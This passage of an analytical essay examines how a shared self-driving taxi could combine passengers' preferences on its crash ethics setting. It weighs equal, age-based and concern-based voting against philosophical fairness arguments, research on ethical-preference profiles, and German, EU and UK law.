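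Almost every opinion about an ethics setting is partly external, because the setting determines how the car treats other people. Suppose a passenger and a pedestrian are in danger, and each wants to be the one the car protects. A woman watching from a balcony wants it to protect the pedestrian. With equal votes, the pedestrian's side wins two to one. If votes are weighted by stated concern, and the two people in danger each rate theirs at 3 while the onlooker rates hers at 7, the pedestrian's side wins 10 to 3. The onlooker's weight of 7 is more than the combined weight of 6 held by the two people who might die.

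Weighting by concern also amplifies hostile preferences. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that adding up satisfactions could favour removing it. The philosopher R. M. Hare called such cases far-fetched, arguing that no real Nazis wanted their victims gone intensely enough to outweigh the suffering. Chang replies that the hatred doesn't have to be extraordinary, because at any given level of it, a large enough majority and a small enough minority will produce the same result. He would exclude such satisfactions from the total.

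A single setting from 0 to 100 gives some protection against prejudice, because passengers can't use it to favor one pedestrian over another. They could do so with a preference vector that has numbers for victims' age, sex or social status, and a concern weight would multiply all of those numbers.

Coleman (1978), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Taking Rights Seriously*, found Dworkin's case against utilitarianism unconvincing. In 1979 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that counting an external preference isn't double counting, because the admirer is a separate person with one preference, which the method counts once. Ignoring it would leave the admirer out. Hart's reply seems right for equal votes on an ethics setting. Without external preferences, the vote would mostly record who wants to survive, with little ethical opinion left to combine. But his reply depends on each person counting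 once, so it doesn't support counting the onlooker's opinion seven times because she feels strongly about someone else's safety.

### What ratings of moral concern measure

Psychologists have studied two kinds of self-report that resemble the taxi question. The first is moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. A widely used questionnaire by Karl Aquino and Americus Reed lists traits such as caring, fair and honest. One part measures how much having these traits matters to respondents privately, and another measures how much they show them to others through clothes, hobbies or membership of organisations.

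In 2016 Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies of moral identity and moral behaviour, such as helping others or not cheating. The average correlation was 0.22, with a margin of error from 0.19 to 0.25, so moral identity accounts for about 5% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow the usual bell curves, the person with the stronger moral identity in a random pair will behave better about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, perhaps because people who describe themselves as moral also describe their behaviour generously.

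So a high rating is only weak evidence of how a passenger behaves, and even weaker evidence of whether the passenger has thought about crashes. A person can be honest and generous without ever having considered how much risk a car should put on its passengers to spare a pedestrian, and the studies did not measure this kind of judgement.

The second kind of self-report measures moral conviction, the sense that a particular opinion reflects one's basic beliefs about right and wrong. It is closer to the taxi question because it concerns a single issue rather than the whole self. In 2005 Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis found that people with strong moral convictions wanted more distance from people who disagreed with them. Groups divided over such an issue showed less goodwill and cooperation, and found it harder to agree on a procedure for settling their differences. These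 effects remained after the researchers accounted for how extreme, important and certain the opinions were, so moral conviction appears to be more than a very strong preference.

This is a problem for a company that weights by concern, because if high ratings partly reflect moral conviction, the extra votes will tend to go to the passengers least willing to compromise. Those passengers may also gain little from the votes. Someone who considers any setting below 90 wrong will be nearly as unhappy with 62.5 as with 53.3, so the other two will have given up 9 points without making that person much happier. A rule that combines settings into a compromise may be the wrong kind of rule for such a person, whatever the weights are.

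### Rating habits as hidden weights

Whatever the question, people also differ in how they use rating scales. Some tend to choose the ends and others stay near the middle. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that Japanese and Taiwanese secondary school students chose the midpoint more often than Canadian and American students did, and that the Americans chose the extremes most often, though the differences were modest. In 2006 Anne-Wil Harzing reported differences in the same kinds of habits across 26 countries. She also found that people chose more middle answers on English questionnaires and more extreme ones on questionnaires in their own language. An app that offered only English could therefore unintentionally give native speakers more votes.

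Some surveys find that older people choose the ends of rating scales more often or agree with statements more readily, while others find no difference. Even a modest difference would matter if the company used ratings as weights. Suppose a city surveys equal numbers of older and younger residents who care equally about ethics, but the older group's ratings average 6 and the younger group's average 4.5 solely because of their rating habits. The older residents then get 57% of the weight, or 1.33 votes each for every vote a younger resident gets. If the older residents want a setting of 40 on average and the younger residents want 60, the combined setting is 48.6 instead of 50.

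The shift is small, but a city that had rejected weighting by age would still be doing it, and might expose itself to a complaint of indirect discrimination. The direction of the shift also depends on the question, because a habit of choosing extremes raises a group's average only when most of its members lean toward the top of the scale. Most people probably do when asked whether ethics matters, since hardly anyone would say that it doesn't.

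The correction used for unbalanced samples would not help, because each age group already has the right number of people and the problem is in their answers. The city could ask each person to rate many topics and compare their concern about cars with their own average. This would remove the effect of a general habit of giving high ratings, but it would also remove a real difference, because someone who cares deeply about every topic would get the same weight as someone who cares a little about every topic.

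### Claiming to care more

So far the passengers have all rated their concern for ethics honestly. Their ratings of 6, 3 and 3 give a setting of 62.5, far above the 20 that the oldest passenger wants. If the oldest passenger claims a 7 instead of a 3, the setting falls to 51.9. The passenger can do this without misreporting a preferred setting or knowing what the others will say.

That lie could change the car's decision and cause a death. Suppose swerving has a 0.4 chance of killing each of three passengers, and driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian. If the pedestrian's weight is 62.5 out of 100 and each passenger's is 37.5, the car swerves because the weighted expected harm is 0.45 for swerving and 0.56 for driving on. If the pedestrian's weight falls to 51.9, the car drives on because the harm is 0.58 for swerving and 0.47 for driving on.

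The other passengers have the same motive. Raising a passenger's weight moves the mean toward that passenger's setting and never past it, so a passenger who has reported their setting honestly can't get a worse result by claiming 7, whatever the others do. If all three claim 7, their weights are equal and the setting is 53.3, the same as equal votes would have given without the extra question.

| Who exaggerates | Ratings (child : adult : oldest) | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
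|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6:3:3 | 62.5 | 50 |
| The oldest | 6:3:7 | 51.9 | 50 |
| The child | 7:3:3 | 64.6 | 90 |
| The child and the oldest | 7:3:7 | 54.1 | 50 |
| Everyone | 7:7:7 | 53.3 | 50 |

The rule does the most damage when only some people exaggerate. If the adult honestly reports a 3 and the other two exaggerate, the adult's share of the weight falls from 25% to 17.6%. The adult isn't worse off in this example, because the child and the oldest passenger have opposing preferences and the result moves from 62.5 to 54.1, which is closer to 50. But if both companions exaggerated and leaned the same way, the result would move further from what the honest passenger wanted.

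A weighted median doesn't solve the problem, because here the passengers report their weights as well as their settings. With honest ratings, the child holds exactly half of the weight and the median is 50, but only just. If the child exaggerates by one point, claiming 7 instead of 6, the child holds more than half and the median jumps to 90. The adult could undo this by claiming 4, which would again leave the child with exactly half, so the passengers would have reason to keep watching one another's ratings and raising their own.

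In a survey of thousands, one person's exaggeration makes almost no difference, and most people would probably not bother to exaggerate. An organised campaign might make a difference. If 20% of respondents all answer 7 and everyone else averages 4, that 20% gets about 30% of the total weight.

The company could look for evidence of concern that is harder to fake, such as donations to road-safety charities, but this would favour passengers with money to give. Other methods, such as quadratic voting and point budgets, give each person a limited amount of influence, so using more on one question leaves less for others. A rating question has no such limit, since answering 7 instead of 1 doesn't reduce a person's influence on other questions.

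### Ethical profiles and a robot with two users

Researchers at the University of L'Aquila in Italy are trying to use ratings to learn more than a single question about ethics can reveal. Their Exosoul project aims to build a "software exoskeleton", a program that deals with websites, robots and other automated systems according to its user's ethical preferences. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati et al., 2023) describes the questionnaire they designed for it. They had abandoned an earlier questionnaire, which sorted people by traits such as honesty, narcissism and idealism, because it predicted behaviour poorly. This is another reason to doubt that a general rating of moral character is a good guide to what someone wants in a particular case.

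The new questionnaire presents 13 everyday situations. In one, a ticket machine breaks down in a post office and a clerk starts writing out numbers by hand. Respondents say whether they would stop to help. They then rate from 1 to 5 how much four things influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experiences, and respect for the law. Alfieri and colleagues state that a high rating on any of these is not a better justification than a low one.

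In the trial, 88 people completed the questionnaire, taking 26 minutes on average. One situation, written to test respect for the law, involved ripe fruit in a private park with an open gate. Of the 88 people, 76 said they would not steal any, and they rated respect for the law at 4.04 on average. But they rated their personal experiences at 4.01, so the answers hardly distinguish the two reasons. Ratings of personal experience were high in nearly every situation, which Alfieri and colleagues regard as a shortcoming. They plan to replace that item with two others, one measuring how gratifying people find their choice and the other how much it supports the image of themselves they present to society. They thus want to measure moral self-image separately, whereas a single question about ethics would mix it in with everything else.

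A taxi company couldn't measure ethical concern by adding up the four ratings, because someone who cared only about the consequences for themselves would score as highly as someone who cared only about those for others.

Later work on the project checks whether people's ratings fit their choices. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* outlines a model that treats helping the clerk but rating the consequences for others 1 as a contradiction, so the program learns nothing from that answer. The model also rejects the answer of someone who rates those consequences 4 but doesn't help. This seems too strict, because someone can take other people's interests seriously and still have a reason not to help, such as a train to catch. Donati and colleagues make the strictness adjustable, from accepting every answer to accepting only perfectly consistent ones. They also criticise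 loaded words in the original situations and change "steal some" to "grab one". "Behaves ethically" in the taxi question is loaded in the same way.

This kind of check could catch careless answers, but not a passenger who wanted extra weight. The oldest passenger could claim to care very much about ethics and ask for 20 without contradicting themselves, because protecting passengers can be an ethical view.

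Exosoul builds a profile for one person at a time. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles to settle conflicts between people. In its example, a robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when an elderly man named Bob asks it to take him to a pharmacy. Each user has already ranked from 1 to 5 how much priority various groups should get. The robot scores each request by adding the ranks of the conditions that apply to the person making it.

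| Condition | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Has a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Is in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| Is elderly | 2 | 4 |

Alice's request scores higher than Bob's by both users' ranks (7 to 2 by hers and 8 to 4 by his), so the robot stays with her. It reaches this result by negotiating on behalf of both users. It makes an offer for one user, revealing one condition at a time, and scores the offer by the other user's ranks. If the offer scores higher than the other user's own request, the robot accepts it for them. If neither side accepts, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served.

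The robot compares two requests by Alice's ranks and then by Bob's. It never adds her numbers to his, so her 4 doesn't have to mean the same as his. Doubling all of Bob's numbers wouldn't change any decision. Rating habits still have some effect, because raising every number by the same amount favours people with more conditions. For example, a request with one condition ranked 3 beats a request with two conditions ranked 1 each. If the user ranks every condition 2 points higher, the first request scores 5 and the second scores 6, so the second wins.

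Reichert and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 10 invented users. In all 90 cases, it gave the result they had worked out by hand from the same profiles. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not that real people would find the rules fair. A decision took one to two seconds, which would be too slow in a crash but fast enough to choose a setting at the start of a ride.

The design also assumes cooperative users. The robot can verify some claims, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, but not what users say they value. If Alice wants to keep the robot, she can rank her own conditions at 5 and everyone else's at 1. Her profile will then hardly ever favour anyone who interrupts, and the default leaves the robot with her. Reichert and colleagues leave deliberate deception to future work, along with the question of how to combine the results when several users disagree.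 That question is the main problem for a taxi with three passengers. The robot can avoid comparing people only when there are two of them and a default that somebody will accept.

### Records of ethical belief

Under any of these schemes, a company would hold information about its customers' moral views. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. It also covers health data, so the robot's records of disabilities and health conditions clearly need an exception, though a passenger's date of birth does not.

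The GDPR doesn't define a philosophical belief, and it is uncertain whether an ethics setting reveals one. For comparison, a British employment appeal tribunal held in 2009 that a belief in man-made climate change and the moral duties that follow from it could qualify for protection. The tribunal said a belief must be genuine, serious, coherent and about a weighty aspect of human life, and must be more than an opinion based on the information available at the time.

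By that test, a setting of 50 chosen on the way to the airport probably wouldn't count. A stored profile showing that someone consistently refuses to trade one life for another, and rates the importance of this at 7, looks much more like a belief. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also covers information from which sensitive facts can be inferred. If a pattern of answers suggested that a passenger was a pacifist or followed a particular religion, the company would probably need an exception for that too.

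Asking how much ethics matters therefore brings the company closer to what Article 9 prohibits than asking for a setting does. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which has to be freely given. A company that refused to carry anyone who wouldn't answer could hardly claim that its passengers had agreed freely. Anonymous data fall outside the regulation, and Alfieri and colleagues relied on this when they collected their questionnaires without asking for consent. A taxi company couldn't rely on it, because it has to connect each rating to a person in a particular car. It could limit the risk by deleting the ratings after the ride, as Reichert and colleagues' robot does with its users' data.

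The company would still need a weight for passengers who decline to answer. If it gives them a 1, they lose most of their vote for keeping their answer private, but if it gives them a 4, a passenger whose honest answer would be 2 doubles their influence by declining.

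## Fairness objections to unequal weights

In the taxi with the 10-year-old, the 40-year-old and the 78-year-old, weighting votes by years left to live gives the oldest passenger one-twelfth of the total vote. Weighting by stated concern, with ratings of 7, 4 and 1, would give the same share to a passenger who said that ethics hardly mattered. Either passenger might dislike the resulting setting. They might also object to having a smaller vote, and that objection would still apply if they got the setting they wanted.

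### Equal say and equal status

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that citizens disagree about what justice requires. Each tends to see justice in a way that fits their own interests and experience, so nobody can safely let the others decide what equal treatment means. Everyone can see that an equal vote is a form of equal treatment, whatever else they disagree about. Giving some citizens more votes would publicly treat the rest as if their interests or judgement counted for less.

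Niko Kolodny makes a related argument in his two "Rule Over None" articles (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks people have a complaint against standing below someone else in a lasting social hierarchy, and that unequal power over shared decisions is part of what makes a hierarchy. On this view, having no say is not wrong in itself. If the company fixes one setting for every ride, no passenger ranks below another. If it uses majority voting with weights of 4:2:1, the child decides alone and has power over the other two.

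Both arguments are about citizens, and both are weaker when applied to a taxi's settings. Christiano's applies to people who share what he calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's basic interests are bound up with everyone else's. Citizens share a state's decisions about schools, property, punishment and war, whereas a taxi's setting divides one kind of risk for twenty minutes among people who will probably never meet again. Kolodny thinks unequal power matters less when people can easily escape it or when its scope is narrow, and an adult who dislikes the weights can usually book another car. Similarly, shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, but hardly anyone thinks a person with ten shares has a lower social rank than a person with a thousand.

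Weighting votes by age differs from weighting them by shareholding, because a shareholder can buy more shares but a 78-year-old can't become younger. Giving old people a smaller vote would also add to the disregard they already face elsewhere, such as when shop assistants talk to an old woman's daughter instead of to her. The weights are harder to avoid if every taxi company uses the same ones. If a regulator adopts a fleet-wide rule, people are close to the position that Christiano and Kolodny describe, because they can't avoid the streets where the cars drive.

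Defenders of weighting votes by stakes can reply that equal respect means equal attention to everyone's interests, so it is not disrespectful to give a smaller vote to someone with less at stake. This reply is convincing when everyone can see who has more at stake, as when neighbours vote on a fence that borders only one garden, but less so when people dispute the stakes. The 78-year-old may well deny having less to lose in a crash than anyone else in the car, and the company would then have to settle that dispute before the vote began.

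With concern weights, the company also has to decide whether passengers can see one another's ratings. Showing the ratings could embarrass passengers by ranking them by moral seriousness in front of strangers. Hiding them would avoid this, but passengers could no longer see whether the company had treated them as equals, and Christiano asks that they be able to see this.

### A reason the disadvantaged person could accept

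Estlund's demand for a justification that people could reasonably accept applies to any unequal weight, not only to extra votes for the wise. T. M. Scanlon developed a similar general test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), under which nobody may impose a principle that someone could reasonably reject. The test compares that person's complaint about the principle with the complaints other individuals would have about the alternatives. Neither philosopher wrote about ethics settings, but the test is easy to apply to the taxi.

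The 78-year-old has a serious complaint. Weights of 7:4:1 raise the setting from 53.3 to 70.8. In the usual crash, the car then swerves and puts all three passengers at risk, whereas it would have driven on under equal votes. The company can't justify this by pointing to the child's longer future, because the extra votes put the child in danger too.

Only the pedestrian, who has a strong complaint against equal votes, gains from the weights. But the company could address that complaint by raising the minimum setting for every ride, without taking votes from the oldest passenger. That passenger can therefore reasonably reject the weights.

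Weighting people by the number of years they will be exposed to a fleet-wide rule might pass the test. If the rule lasts 20 years, a 78-year-old with ten years left to live could accept half as much weight as a 40-year-old, because everyone would then have the same say for each year of exposure.

The German government's ethics commission applied a related test to crash programming in its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. It thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this lowered every road user's risk equally. The programming would then have been in the interest even of the people it later harmed, because nobody knew beforehand who they would be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk in advance. It still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice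 one person to save several.

Age weights would fail a test like this because a 78-year-old knows their age before getting into the car, so they are not taking a gamble that might have gone their way.

Concern weights are easier to justify to the people who lose influence under them, because those people chose their own ratings. With the earlier ratings of 6, 3 and 3, the 40-year-old has a quarter of the total weight. If she gave a 3 because she doesn't much mind what the setting is, she has little reason to object when people who do mind have more say.

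Someone who rates her concern at 3 may be modest rather than unconcerned. She may doubt her own moral judgement, or think that a 7 is for people who have given their lives to a cause. Weighting by stated concern would then shift influence from people who doubt themselves to people who don't, and she could not accept that as a reason for giving her views less weight.

She also answered a question about her concern, not about how many votes she wanted. If the company told her in advance that her answer would determine her votes, answering 3 would come close to consenting to fewer votes. But everyone who knew this would have a motive to answer 7, so the ratings would probably no longer measure concern.

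### Equality over complete lives

The whole-lives defence of fair innings can also support age-weighted votes, because age differs from race and sex in that everyone passes through each age. A rule that gave men two votes and women one would give women less say for life. Suppose instead that everyone under 60 has two votes and everyone else has one. A person who rides from age 20 to 80 has two votes for 40 years and one vote for 20, as does everyone else who lives that long. If equality is measured over complete lives, the rule treats them all equally.

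This defence works well for burdens that people can spread over a lifetime. A worker who pays into a pension scheme at 40 gets the money back at 70. A crash can't be evened out this way. Most people who take thousands of rides will never be in a crash where the setting matters. If someone is in one at 78, the extra weight their vote had at 30 is no help, and they may have no later rides to make up for it.

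A defender of age weights can answer that a fair lottery doesn't become unfair when somebody loses it. Before any crash happens, each person can expect the same influence over their lifetime. This is a good answer, but it assumes that everyone lives under the weights from birth and rides equally often at every age.

As with fair innings, the defence doesn't cover people who are already old when the rule begins, because they missed some or all of the years when they would have had two votes. If they live to 80, someone who is 70 on that day has one vote for all 10 years, and someone who is 50 has two votes for 10 years and one for 20. Only people who are 20 or younger when the rule begins get the full 40 years of double votes, so the defence won't cover everyone until about 60 years later, when the last of those who were over 20 have died.

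The company could avoid this unfairness by taking the second vote only from people who have had it since they were 20. But everyone would then have two votes for the first 40 years, which amounts to equal voting with a plan to change it later.

Riding habits also vary. Under a rule that favours younger people, a woman who drives her own car until she is 75 and then switches to shared taxis would cast nearly all her votes at the lower weight. Someone who dies at 30 would never get the larger vote under a rule that favours experience.

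Some philosophers doubt that equality between complete lives is all that matters. In "Equality and Time" (1989), Dennis McKerlie imagined a society in which one group lives far better than another until the two change places, so that everyone's life is equally good overall. Most people would still find something wrong with the inequality at each moment, and McKerlie argued that equality must also apply to parts of a life.

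Juliana Bidadanure, in *Justice Across Ages* (2021), accepts comparisons between complete lives for many purposes but adds that people of different ages should be able to live together as equals at any given time. She accepts some rules that use age, and has defended quotas for young members of parliament, which can bring an underrepresented group closer to equality. Reducing a 78-year-old to one vote in twelve makes that person less equal to the other passengers, and the larger vote they might have had at 20 doesn't change how the others treat them now.

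### Groups that rate themselves lower

The complete-lives defence doesn't apply to concern weights, because people don't pass through every level of concern as they do through every age. Someone who gives modest answers at 20 may still give them at 70. If a whole group tends to answer modestly, its members may have less say throughout their lives.

Lawyers call this kind of problem indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule applies to everyone in the same way but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The taxi app asks everyone the same question, but people from different countries and language groups use rating scales somewhat differently. If a minority's ratings average 4 and everyone else's average 5, the minority's votes count on average 80% as much as other people's.

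Weighting people by age can also reduce the influence of groups that the rule doesn't mention. Women live longer than men on average, so giving less weight to people over 80 would affect more women than men.

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, an expert group advising the European Commission, recommended that independent bodies that include consumer or user organisations regularly audit the algorithms in automated vehicles. The experts warned that discrimination can be a deliberate strategy or an unintended result of biased data. An audit of the taxi company's ratings would show that one group averaged 4 and another 5, but not whether the first group cared less or was only more reluctant to use the top of the scale.

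If the first group really does care less, a defender can say that the rule is meant to give it a smaller share. Equal votes also affect groups differently, since a group that cares deeply gets no extra weight. The company could try to remove the disparity by adjusting every group to the same average, but it would have to ask passengers about their ethnicity or nationality, and the adjustment would erase real differences along with false ones. The defender's argument justifies the weights only if the company has other evidence that the groups' concern differs. Without such evidence, equal votes are safer because they don't depend on how people use a scale.

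### People outside the car

A 78-year-old with one vote in twelve has about 8% of the weight, while a pedestrian has none. If the three passengers had equal votes, adding an equal vote of 100 from the pedestrian would raise the mean from 53.3 to 65. This increase is more than twice the effect of giving the child three votes and the others two each.

Giving the passengers equal votes does not protect the pedestrian. If all three passengers asked for 0, the car would drive on even if this were certain to kill the pedestrian.

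The problem also arises in ordinary traffic. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about a self-driving car that is taking a commuter to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first, though they were more flexible about obeying traffic rules. The commuter's hurry is a reason to overtake, but much of the risk falls on the cyclist. If three commuters voted on how boldly the car should overtake, their votes could be weighted equally and the cyclist would still have no say.

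Kolodny's argument applies more strongly between passengers and pedestrians than among passengers. An adult passenger can take another car, but pedestrians can't realistically avoid every taxi, and the passengers have a power over pedestrians that pedestrians don't have over them.

Companies can't ask the pedestrians a car will meet on a single ride, because they don't know in advance who they will be, but a fleet-wide vote can include people who mainly walk or cycle. Without such a vote, frequent passengers have an advantage, even though most passengers are also pedestrians at other times. Someone who takes one taxi a week and walks past a hundred others has a vote only in the one they ride in, and people who can't afford taxis have no vote.

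A better reply is that people can be protected without having a vote. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) describes an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben, based on John Rawls's theory of justice. The algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre whose worst-off person has the best chance. In the usual crash, the worst-off person has a 0.5 chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 0.3 chance if it drives on, so the car swerves. The pedestrian does better under this rule, which uses nobody's opinion, than under an equal vote among the passengers. However, swerving more than doubles the expected deaths, from 0.7 to 1.5.

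If a company argues that pedestrians need protection but not a vote, it weakens its case for asking passengers about their preferences, because it is hard to see why passengers would need more than protection.

### German rules

Most rules for self-driving cars concern life weights because they deal mainly with how a car may treat people in a crash. Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge said a car may not choose between a child and an older person on such grounds because human dignity is inviolable.

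Rule 9 doesn't mention opinion weights. On a natural interpretation, a company could give young passengers extra votes and still obey the rule, as long as the resulting setting ignored the ages of the people in danger. A car that used averaged preference vectors would break the rule if those vectors included a value for victims' ages, even if every voter counted equally.

Rule 9 also says that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved, which seems to exclude any shared setting of 0. And the commission held that nobody may oblige a car's user to give up their own life for others. A 78-year-old who asked for 20 and got 70.8 could argue that the vote had imposed such an obligation. This too is interpretation, and it would also count against equal votes if they put a passenger at more risk than the passenger had agreed to.

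The commission's rules are only guidelines, but Germany put a similar ban into law in 2021, when it added provisions on driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). In the version that applied in November 2023, section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not apply any further weighting by personal characteristics. The clause doesn't mention age, but it would be strange to read it as allowing weighting by age.

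The clause most naturally covers only life weights, because it limits how the system treats people in danger. A lawyer could argue for a wider reading in a shared taxi, where the voters are themselves in danger. A setting based on age-weighted votes would let a personal characteristic influence which lives the car puts at risk. The clause doesn't mention votes, so both readings are interpretations. It is also unclear whether the clause allows ethics settings at all, although being inside or outside a car looks more like a position on the road than a personal characteristic.

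The government's bill of March 2021, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), had the same clause but protected passengers less. It defined a safe stop as one that made other road users and third parties as safe as possible, and the Act adds the people in the car. The Act also requires that passengers, not only a technical supervisor, can deactivate the vehicle at any time. This seems to give each passenger an equal power to end the ride, which no weighting of votes can reduce, though that power is of little use in the last second before a crash.

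### European and British rules

The EU expert group (Bonnefon and colleagues) made non-binding recommendations that would let cars behave differently around road users who suffer disproportionate harm for the time they spend on the road. A car might give cyclists more space, for example, provided that the total harm to other road users didn't rise. The group denied that this would value cyclists' safety more highly, and described it as correcting an existing inequality. It would judge crash dilemmas by whether the car had distributed risk fairly beforehand. These recommendations bear on life weights because they concern the treatment of people at risk.

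The group's recommendation against discriminatory service is more relevant to weighting opinions. It covers unequal access to service and unequal quality of service, and its examples of discriminatory grounds include race, gender and income but not age. Applying it to unequal weights would require interpreting a smaller vote as a worse service. The report's principle of inclusive deliberation deals with opinions directly, since it calls for hearing all groups in society. It doesn't require equal weights, but consulting only passengers wouldn't satisfy it.

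Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground and lists age among its examples. Its wording is broad enough to cover both kinds of weight, but the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. A regulator that imposed an age-weighted setting under EU vehicle rules would probably have to justify it under Article 21. It is much less certain that the article applies to a private taxi company. The EU's main legislation against age discrimination covers employment, and member states failed for well over a decade to agree on a 2008 proposal to extend this protection to services.

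Article 21 also lists "political or any other opinion". Someone might argue that giving less weight to people who state low concern discriminates by opinion, but this is a weak argument, because the rating measures how much people care, not what they think.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the European Commission's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, is more specific about life weights. It bars weighting by personal characteristics when human lives are unavoidably at risk, and it doesn't allow a car to prioritize protecting the people inside it over those outside. On a natural reading, a car approved under this regulation couldn't use a setting below 50, so the company would have to refuse the 78-year-old's setting of 20 no matter how many votes that passenger had.

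In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 has prohibited age discrimination in services since October 2012. It covers the terms on which a company provides a service, and a passenger's vote on the ethics setting is plausibly one of those terms. On this interpretation, the Act covers opinion weights. A company may treat customers differently because of their age if it can show that this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It has no such general defence for treating them differently because of race or sex.

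In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), a case about a law firm that made a partner retire at 65, the UK Supreme Court accepted that fairness between generations could be a legitimate aim. A taxi company could make the same argument, but it would have to explain why giving some people a smaller vote because of their age was proportionate when it could have given everyone an equal vote. The ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults, so a 10-year-old with no vote would have no claim under it.

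The Act's rules on indirect discrimination could apply to concern weights. If an app that offered only English led some foreign passengers to give lower concern ratings, they could complain of race discrimination, because the Act treats nationality as part of race. The company would then have to justify using the ratings.

The Act gives people less protection against unequal weights on their lives than against unequal weights on their votes. A pedestrian isn't using the taxi service, so the ban on discrimination in services would not clearly protect an old pedestrian from a car that spared younger ones. On this reading, a passenger whose vote counted for less might have a better claim than a pedestrian who had no vote.

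## Alternatives to unequal weights

People who want to weight opinions by age or stated concern usually have a reasonable aim, such as protecting children, taking strong preferences seriously, or giving careful judgements more influence than careless ones. A taxi company or regulator could pursue these aims without giving anyone a smaller vote. Most methods for doing so come from voting theory or from other kinds of machine, so it is often uncertain how well they would work for a car's ethics setting.

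### Fixed protections and guardians

The simplest way to protect a child in the car is to set limits, before anyone votes, that the vote can't override. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes software with such a limit, a maximum acceptable risk. The car sorts its possible paths into levels and has to choose from the best level available. A path that exceeds the maximum risk falls to a lower level, so the car can take it only if there are no paths in a higher level. For example, if overtaking some cyclists would exceed the maximum, the car stays behind them.

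In the usual crash, swerving exposes each passenger to a risk of 0.5, and driving on exposes the pedestrian to a risk of 0.7. With a risk limit of 0.6, the car therefore swerves no matter how the passengers voted. With a limit of 0.1, both manoeuvres exceed the limit, so the vote decides. Any realistic limit would be far below 0.1, so it would not decide this crash either, but it could make such crashes rarer by making the car slow down and leave more room.

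A car that only minimised total risk could put most of the remaining risk on a few people, and a limit on each person's risk would prevent the worst cases of this. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that cars should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce deaths and injuries. The car would have to check the limit for each person separately because, as Tolksdorf and colleagues argue, a plan that lowers risk from the car's own perspective may not lower it for every road user.

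Fixed principles can also conflict. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a dispute over a planner that follows four ethical principles. A critic argues that some of these principles may directly oppose each other in certain situations. A limit of 0.6 creates a similar conflict in the usual crash, because it makes the car swerve, which more than doubles the expected number of deaths.

Somebody also has to choose the limit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that governments already make such choices implicitly when they set speed limits, which trade safety against traffic flow. People will disagree about the number, as they do about ethics settings, but legislators can debate it for months, and pedestrians can vote in the elections that choose those legislators.

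Children can't vote for legislators, so a guardian could speak for them. Courts in several countries appoint someone to represent a child's interests in family cases, and since 2005 England has had a Children's Commissioner who speaks for children on public policy. A guardian for ethics settings would have no extra votes, unlike a parent with a proxy vote, but could argue for a lower limit before the vote. The limit would not have to mention age, because a limit that protects everyone on board also protects the child.

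Fixed protections don't reflect how strongly people feel. Two passengers with different settings within the limits still need a way to settle their disagreement.

### Quadratic voting and point budgets

Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care about an issue by spending more points on it than on others. Casting v votes on an issue, for or against, takes v² points, so one vote takes 1 point, two take 4 and ten take 100. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a voter who casts four votes for one option, three against another and one for a third, using 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 points.

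In the original version of quadratic voting, by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, people pay for votes with money, and the system divides each person's payment among the other voters. In 2017 Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested instead giving everyone the same number of points to spend across several yes-or-no votes, which stops rich people from buying more influence.

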